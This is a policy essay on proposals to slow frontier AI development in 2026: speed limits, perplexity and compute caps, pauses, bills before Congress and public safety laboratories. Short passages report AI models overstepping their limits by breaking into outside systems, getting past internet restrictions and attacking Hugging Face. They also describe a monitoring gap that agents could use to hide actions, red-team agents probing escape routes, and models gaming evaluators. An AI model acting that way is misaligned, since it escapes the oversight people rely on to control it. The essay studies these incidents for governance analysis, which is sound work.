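In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed outside testers could block a model's training or release.

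Zvi supports the first three principles but doubts they would stop a company determined to get around them. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. He also reports that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Limited access is also a problem for AI Futures Project's auditors. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), worries instead about the regulator, because Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but little about who would control the officials able to switch it off.

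The speed limit is the most original of the five principles. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to help train later ones. The wait would give people time to study each model first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

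If five generations of models each took four months to build, one after another, the fifth would be ready after 20 months. Adding a wait between each generation and the next would mean four waits. If all work stopped during them, 60-day waits would add about eight months in total, and 90-day waits about twelve.

These figures are upper bounds because developers would keep working during each wait. They could use the previous model, which helped build the current one, and could also collect data and run experiments. Suppose research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. In a wait of w months, developers using the previous model do work that would take w/r months with the new one, so each wait delays them by w(1 − 1/r) months. The table treats 60 and 90 days as two and three months.

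| Wait | Fifth model if all work stops during waits | If each new model doubles research speed (r = 2) | If each new model adds 25% (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 60 days | 28 months | 24 months | 21.6 months |
| 90 days | 32 months | 26 months | 22.4 months |

The last column is probably the most realistic for now. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Several generations of models contributed to that increase, so one new model probably adds much less than a doubling. A 90-day wait would then gain only two or three months over five generations.

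The wait is more useful as insurance against a runaway acceleration. In the earlier example, where each generation takes half as long as the one before, ten generations would arrive in under two years. Nine 90-day waits could add another 2.2 years, and they would have the most effect if each new model were a big improvement on the last. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, so the delay could exceed these limits.

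A company could evade the rule by starting work on the next model before finishing the current one, or by releasing many small upgrades and claiming that none counts as a new frontier model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer who works with AI agents, points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and that outsiders can't see whether it keeps to the wait. A law with embedded evaluators could fix part of this if the evaluators got the access they were promised.

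### Limits based on perplexity

Compute limits and waiting periods restrict how developers build a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposes limiting the resulting model. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain score on a measure called perplexity until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, because −log(p) is 0 when p = 1 and grows as p falls. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

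On its internal code, OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. These small changes in loss came with big changes in what the models could do. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

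The main advantage of a limit like this is that better algorithms don't get around it. If a new method produces a better model from the same chips, the score improves and the model reaches the limit sooner. Developers can also check the score during training and stop before the model exceeds the limit.

But perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Pachocki says it misses the very large gains from letting models reason step by step. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. A company could also keep improving its models under such a limit by deliberately ending pretraining just short of it and putting its effort into later stages.

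Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. A score of 0.8 on tokens that average four bytes is as good as 1.0 on tokens that average five, since both come to 0.2 per byte. Companies can correct for this by measuring per byte, but they also need to test on the same text. Microsoft showed that this is possible when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private. Under a limit, companies that now want the best possible score would also have a reason to want a worse one.

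Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit or a date for introducing it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. Eight days later Altman and Brockman built on his idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first test for going further would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

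Altman's proposal addresses a danger the other proposals mostly leave out, that people could lose control even of a well-intentioned AI. But perplexity compares models with each other, so it can't measure how far a model exceeds people. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Diario TI points out that it gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would monitor the companies and what would happen to one that broke the rules. Without penalties, each company would still have the incentives described in the racing models, and would have to trust its competitors not to exceed the limit first.

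### Whether better algorithms would defeat a compute cap

An objection to both compute caps and permanent bans is that building a dangerous system takes less compute as methods improve. Scher and colleagues agree that models trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP would improve over time, perhaps by a lot.

The coalition could lower the cap as methods improved, but only up to a point. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third every year, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP over about 4.2 years to keep capability constant. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s could do that much computation in a week, and anyone could own that many without monitoring. Governments would then have to track chips in ordinary offices and universities. This rate of improvement is only an illustration, but any steady rate would eventually lead to the same problem.

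Supporters of a cap can answer in part that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test most ideas by training models, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A cap would therefore slow the improvements that undermine it, as would a ban on some research, but nobody knows by how much. AI that does research could counteract this slowdown, because it would let a hidden project replace hundreds of skilled people with software.

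A compute cap could thus more plausibly delay AI development by some years than stop it permanently. Limits on measured capability could in principle last longer, but inspectors can apply them only to models they know about, so they would still need chip tracking to find the others.

### Whether a pause would build an overhang

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause could make AI more dangerous. She expected companies to build up an "overhang", or unused capacity to train stronger models, during the pause. When it ended, they would use all of that capacity at once, and AI would advance suddenly instead of gradually. She also thought a pause would slow alignment research, because alignment researchers learn by working with new models.

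The size of the jump in effective compute after a pause depends on what else the pause stops. If effective compute keeps growing fourfold each year during a two-year ban on large training runs, developers could start the next run with 16 times as much as before. If the ban slowed growth to a doubling each year, because investors bought fewer chips and researchers ran fewer experiments, the jump would be fourfold.

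Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they doubled the permitted amount of training compute every three months, they would spread a 16-fold increase over a year. This works only while the rules are in force, and an international agreement could collapse suddenly. AI Futures Project, which compares idle chips to dry tinder, has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to keep either side from racing ahead with its stockpile if the agreement fails. Reserving 70% of compute for customers could add to this danger, because companies would keep earning money and buying chips that they could later switch to training.

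No government has imposed a pause since 2023, so Belrose's prediction has not been tested directly. OpenAI's perplexity scores offer some indirect evidence. They changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a better score for the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. An overhang would produce roughly this pattern. But no rule caused the period of little change, models kept improving during it through better reasoning, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be partly an artefact of the measurement.

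The argument that a pause would leave alignment researchers with too little to study has become weaker, because, as Amodei says, current models already misbehave in ways that researchers can study. The hardware argument has become stronger. Praveen Agrawal, a bank executive quoted by NDTV, thinks data centres already under construction will keep AI models improving through 2028. If training paused now and construction continued, a very large stock of unused computing power would build up.

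Overhang is therefore a good reason to restrict chips as well as training, and to prefer rules that slow development steadily over a ban that might end suddenly, but not a good reason to do nothing. Even if developers eventually made up all the lost ground, people would still have gained time. Companies that never slow down already use new chips as fast as they can get them.

### The bills before Congress

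American lawmakers have proposed several of these limits. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in June 2026. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The bill went to committees and has not become law. Data centres are large and easy to find, so the moratorium would be simple to enforce, and it would reduce overhang by limiting the supply of computing power. But it would take effect slowly because so much is already under construction, and companies could build abroad. The investor Ritesh Malik, quoted by NDTV, already sees an opportunity for India.

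The bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence goes much further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or capable enough to dominate people. The word "match" means the ban would also cover human-level AI, which several companies are openly trying to build. There is no agreed test for human-level or superhuman AI, so regulators would need a measurable limit, such as compute or test scores, to enforce the ban.

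Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of advanced AI maintain ways to shut their systems down. The Frontier Act resembles Amodei's plan most closely, but its suspension power would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time.

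The White House opposes broad limits. Its legislative framework of March 2026 rejected a new federal body to regulate AI and asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be able to pass AI legislation but says the White House may not welcome it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV cites, 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation.

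People who want AI regulated do not necessarily want it slowed, however, and the president can veto a bill. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Malik thinks sweeping new laws are unlikely before Trump's term ends in 2029. Until then, he expects hearings, scrutiny of data centres and a fight over state laws. Pachocki fears that AI could greatly speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027. If Malik is right, Congress is unlikely to impose a waiting period by then.

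Export controls could become law much sooner. Lawmakers are negotiating over three measures to include in a defence bill that Congress must pass before the end of 2026, and both Amodei and OpenAI support them. The measures would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Better tracking could one day help enforce a treaty, but for now these measures would slow China's developers without limiting American ones.

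## Voluntary pauses by AI companies

Companies can slow down without waiting for Congress, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so for weeks at a time. Their pauses provide some evidence on whether one company can hold back while its rivals carry on. In the racing models, the answer to that question comes only from assumed payoffs.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic held back a model long before the recent pauses. In the summer of 2022 it finished training its chatbot, Claude, and Amodei decided to keep testing it rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway.

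The next year Anthropic promised to pause again if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each level of AI capability, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version, which dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slows down alone will fall behind. The argument is coherent, but rivals now know they can't count on Anthropic's restraint, which weakens the trust a stag hunt requires.

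In 2025, OpenAI promised that if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards. Senator Sanders reminded the company of this in an August letter, which Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces. By then OpenAI had decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused many Astra jobs until they met a stricter security standard, while jobs that already met it continued. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the safeguards were strong enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

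### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (Google's head of AI safety). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

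The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the ability to slow down later rather than a pause. One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Others were more alarmed, including Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he said his numbers change from day to day. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies fear a runaway acceleration, but weak evidence that they would support halting work now.

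In September Amodei argued that the slowdown should begin, citing faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thinks some coordination between companies would need government support because it is legally difficult.

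Altman replied that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* adds that OpenAI now writes "safety cases" before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

### What stopped and what continued

The pauses followed several incidents in which companies' AI models broke into outside systems or got around limits on their internet access. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for good results. The table combines the companies' statements with dates from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and WPXI. Anthropic described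 its August pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run was also on hold | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Securing research systems and extending monitoring | OpenAI |
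| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations | Other training | Improving alignment and security | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Security tests using AI agents | A model had gained limited internet access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of other models | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
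| Anthropic | November to January (planned) | Pretraining of the next model | Other research, some new releases | Protecting model weights and improving alignment | Anthropic, with some legal pressure from its share prospectus |
| Anthropic | 14 days after training each new frontier model, announced 30 November | Use of that model to make later models more capable | Safety and security research | Slowing recursive self-improvement | Anthropic, unless evaluators get access |

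Anthropic has also paused the general release of some advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back has caused "costly delays".

Both companies appear to have used the time for safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. During its September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, then closed the routes to the internet that they found. A pause of less than two weeks can therefore be long enough to fix software. Alignment is a harder problem, and neither company has shown that a few weeks made much difference to it.

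### Whether rivals carried on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, having originally planned to start pretraining its next model that month. Tech Trenches concludes that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. But a model released today reflects months of earlier work, so these dates show that rivals kept selling but are weak evidence of how fast they were training.

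The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, thinks one company's pause makes it easier for others to stop. Events are compatible with this. OpenAI paused training in the summer, Anthropic paused some of its own, and both went further in the autumn. However, they were reacting to similar incidents, which could explain the sequence even if neither influenced the other. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which suggests the companies did not coordinate their pauses.

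Anthropic's position has changed. Tech Trenches describes a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. By November it was delaying pretraining without that condition, which is hard to reconcile with its February argument that a company can't risk slowing down alone. Perhaps it decided that the danger had grown, or perhaps it was far enough ahead to risk a six-week delay.

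### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes staff time and delayed research. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

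The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two training pauses did, because the pauses together lasted only 25 days and the monitoring is meant to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips and all its research depended on monitored inference, a year's work would take about 14.4 months. The real delay must be smaller, because much of the work doesn't need monitoring and OpenAI can buy more chips.

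Anthropic gave up more time by holding back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet in September Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, so the delay evidently had not put it out of contention. Anthropic may also have kept some of the benefit by using Mythos in its own research before releasing it.

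Investors didn't punish the company either. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October and quoted in Tech Trenches, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors and reduce revenue. Investors still made the offering the largest on record. The share price also jumped on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weaker evidence because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

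None of this shows that a company could pause for long without losing its lead. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, and a second would use up nearly all the rest. The year or two Amodei wants for alignment research is as long as about nine to seventeen such delays.

### Whether total progress slowed

The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether the pauses slowed AI progress as a whole. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, in a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October, when some of the pauses were under way. The pauses didn't stop the acceleration, but progress might have been even faster without them. METR's comparison also covers a whole year, so it probably wouldn't detect a delay of a few weeks.

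General capability indices, which combine scores from many tests, have the same problem. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave it about 0.6 points lower than otherwise, and one strong new model could easily hide the difference. The 2026 pauses stopped only part of the work at one company at a time, so their effect on an index would be smaller. Anthropic's delay to pretraining could have a larger effect, but that effect would appear only when the company finishes the model, well into 2027 if training takes months.

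### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. An invented delay is unlikely, though, because the prospectus disclosed a delay five weeks before Amodei's essay, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. The passages quoted don't give a start or end date, and they mention only the theft of model weights as a reason, whereas Amodei's essay adds alignment.

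Anthropic also decides when it is ready to resume. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, so he both sets the standard and judges whether the company has met it. OpenAI likewise decided for itself that its systems were safe enough to restart training in October. Amodei acknowledges that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The law he outlined in November would put independent evaluators inside the companies.

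Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn far less would eventually apply to work there, and that those who earn as much would probably depend on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

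Outsiders can uncover real problems, but the companies still control much of what the public learns. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and published several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Completely captured evaluators would probably not have published that. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

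### Whether the companies gain from regulation

Critics also suspect the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the industry or its largest members. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but also that he has consistently asked for the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Tech Trenches adds that a company with $81 billion from new shareholders can easily pay for testing and evaluators, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money.

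Amodei replies that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That protects most start-ups, though not a newcomer about to catch up. OpenAI argues that common standards are needed so that cautious companies don't lose out to careless ones. Which side is right depends on the rule. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget. A waiting period before using new models for research would slow the leader most, because its models probably speed up research the most, so it would be an odd choice for Anthropic if the company wanted only to protect its position.

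The timing of Amodei's announcements is weaker evidence of self-interest. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings often come close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that this proves nothing. If a company has ten such events a year, at least three weeks apart, then 210 of the year's 365 days (58%) fall within ten days of one, so many warnings would come close to an event by chance.

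Critics can also point to a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws, and in November Amodei called for federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. He has not yet published the text of such a bill.

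## Proposals for a large public safety research programme

AI companies still judge for themselves when it is safe to resume training, and they control much of the evidence. A government could fund its own research rather than rely on theirs. Since 2023 several writers have proposed doing so on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but they use the name for very different things. Some want a programme that only studies how to make AI safe. Others want the government to help build the most powerful AI under close control, and a commission that advises the US Congress wants a programme aimed at winning the AI race.

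### Why governments might need to pay

Much safety knowledge is a public good, meaning many people can use it at once and its discoverer can't easily charge them for it. If a company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, it pays for all the work but gets only part of the benefit, because competitors can copy the method and the public is safer whoever uses it. Companies therefore tend to do less of this research than would be best for everyone.

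A simple model with invented numbers shows how big the gap could be. Suppose that once total spending on safety research has reached S, another dollar is worth b/S dollars to each company. If b is $100 million, a company stops when S reaches $100 million, because after that it gets back less than it spends. Five such companies also stop at $100 million in total, since each benefits from what the others have spent. If they could make binding promises, they would spend $500 million in total. If the research is also worth 20 times as much to the rest of the world as to one company, the best total for everyone combined is $2.5 billion.

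In the model, public spending can also displace private spending. If a government spends $60 million on research that companies would have done anyway, the companies cut their own spending by $60 million and the total doesn't change. Real companies wouldn't adjust so exactly, but public money does more good where companies have little reason to spend. They already have plenty of reason to fund research on making products follow instructions, because customers want that.

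Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that some useful work is neglected, such as training large models that are easier to understand but work less well. Researchers might learn a lot from such models, but no company is in a hurry to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) similarly worries that companies concentrate on the kind of AI they can sell most easily, and wants the state to fund other designs that might be easier to interpret and control.

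But governments, like companies, are tempted to let others pay for safety research, because a discovery made in Britain also protects people in the United States and China.

Some safety work also needs information that only governments have. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and governments keep much of that secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews, which give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency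 access before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the law would achieve little unless the agency had enough staff to finish its reviews on time.

Governments can also protect a laboratory better than companies do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign government takes level 4 or 5. Staff at those levels might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside, and answer questions about their finances and sex lives. Some government sites also exclude foreigners. Belfield expects these conditions to slow research and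 make researchers harder to recruit and keep. A safety programme would probably have to impose them only on its most dangerous work and do the rest in ordinary offices.

The last argument for public research is that government scientists have less reason to hide bad results. A company that finds its own model dangerous may lose sales, while a public laboratory has nothing to sell, though it does answer to politicians. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's director was fired in April within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though others think closer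 ties could bring the centre more money.

By contrast, the private groups METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they found at OpenAI. Whether the public hears bad news therefore seems to depend less on who pays the researchers than on who can stop them from publishing. A government that wanted candid results could give its laboratory a legal right to publish and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

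### Programmes that only study safety

In May 2023 a sociologist writing in Salon proposed a "San Francisco Project", an international effort more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. He thought a pause in AI development was politically infeasible, so he wanted to speed up safety research instead. The project would focus strictly on safety to avoid advancing AI capabilities further.

He left its form open. It could be a single facility with no connection to outside networks, a set of large grants to university laboratories, or a series of cash prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to the alignment problem. With prizes, the government pays only for success, but judges have to be able to recognise it, and that is a large part of the problem. A model that behaves perfectly in front of the judges may have inferred what they were testing for. Smaller prizes for results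 that judges can check, such as finding a flaw that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, would be more practical.

TBI's more detailed proposal is for Britain to create a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would develop ways to test, interpret and contain the most capable models. Sentinel would stay close enough to the frontier to understand it but would not advance capabilities without also improving safety. It could also judge when superintelligence had become likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown. TBI wants it to form the core of an international regulator within five years. It would combine research and regulation because nobody yet knows which rules would work, and finding out will take research.

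For a sense of scale, TBI cites the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind spent before its merger with Google's other AI team. TBI would rather have no laboratory than one too poorly funded to matter globally. That is surely too strong, since Britain's existing AI Security Institute tests new AI systems with about a fifteenth of DeepMind's budget then. A small laboratory can find dangers in other people's models, although it would struggle to develop a rival way of building AI.

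Companies could at first promise to give Sentinel their code and other details, and a law could later require it. TBI also suggests that companies above a certain size might have to join, and that governments might buy the most capable models only after Sentinel had evaluated them. The purchasing rule is probably the easiest to carry out, because a government can decide what it buys without a treaty. But it would have much less effect on a company that earns most of its money from other customers.

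### Building powerful AI in order to control it

Hammond's proposed safety project would also train models far more powerful than companies could afford to train. He sorts AI work into three tiers. Companies could continue nearly all their current commercial work unchanged. To develop models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights secret. They could carry out the most dangerous training only in secure, government-owned data centres under official supervision. The government would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety research and would also give academics large models to study.

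Hammond wants the government to train models before doing so becomes profitable, so that it learns about the dangers while there is still time to prepare. If companies increase their training compute fourfold every year, a government run with 16 times as much compute as theirs would show what they will have in two years. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million, so a run 16 times as large would have cost up to $3.2 billion, in line with the "several billion dollars" he asked for.

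Getting such a preview has become much harder since 2023. If a leading model now costs $800 million to train, the same two-year preview would cost $12.8 billion, and the government would need another, larger training run to keep its lead. Better post-training also accounts for more of the progress than it used to, so a government with more chips but worse methods might learn little about what companies will build next.

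A preview is also dangerous if the model itself is dangerous. Hammond would rather find out under controlled conditions whether AI can suddenly become superintelligent. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, he says, either we are dead anyway or the project gives us solid evidence for shutting AI development down. He leaves out a third possibility, that the project itself causes a disaster which slower development would have postponed or prevented. His precautions are stricter than those of today's companies, since his data centres would not be connected to outside networks. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also came out of a controlled test, and spies or careless employees can carry a model out of an isolated data centre.

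"CERN for AI" is another name with several meanings. CERN is the European physics laboratory where many countries share particle accelerators too expensive for any of them alone. Belfield explains that people have used the phrase for a shared laboratory for AI in general, for AI that benefits society, for AI safety, and for frontier AI. TBI compares Sentinel to a CERN for AI, and the European Commission was reportedly considering spending up to €100 billion over five to seven years on AI research modelled on CERN. A shared safety laboratory could publish nearly everything, but a shared frontier laboratory would have to protect its models from theft, including by some governments that might want to join.

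Belfield therefore prefers to compare his own proposal to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the costs, and private companies do most of the building. (He admits that the F-35 is notorious for its delays and overspending.) His allied public-private partnership would bring together the US government, democratic allies and the leading chip and AI companies. It would proceed in steps:

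1. The members agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a data centre, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model with careful risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If that succeeds, they decide every year or two whether to build a larger one.
4. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a time. Private developers then have to join it or work on smaller models.
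5. The partnership lets rival countries monitor some of its work as part of arms control agreements.

The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others. Members could use the finished model through the partnership's servers, or licensed organisations could run copies in their own countries.

Belfield ranks this design against private companies and a purely national project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. Feasibility deserves extra weight because the other advantages depend on the project starting at all.

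His case for sharing costs has also weakened. He expected the largest training runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which only a few companies could afford, and only by risking their survival. Companies have since announced data centre investments on that scale. They need public money less than he expected, so a government would have less to offer them in return for joining.

The better argument for the partnership is that one project would replace several competing ones. In the racing models, having fewer teams usually makes a disaster less likely, and a comfortable lead leaves the winner time for precautions. But a single project concentrates power and may commit everyone to the same mistaken method. It would also weaken one of the reasons for public research, because officials who had spent $100 billion on a model would have much the same reason as a company to play down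 its faults. A government that chose this design would need a separate safety laboratory, with its own budget and the right to publish, to check the project.

### A programme to win the race

According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress instead recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison in February 2025, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

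A race programme might pay for good safety research, because a government doesn't want to lose control of its own AI. But its aim is to finish first, so if its researchers found a serious danger six months before China was likely to catch up, they would be under pressure to carry on, whereas a safety laboratory could publish the warning. The race programme would also bring the risks that Katzke and Futerman describe, above all that China might respond by attacking or by speeding up its own AI development.

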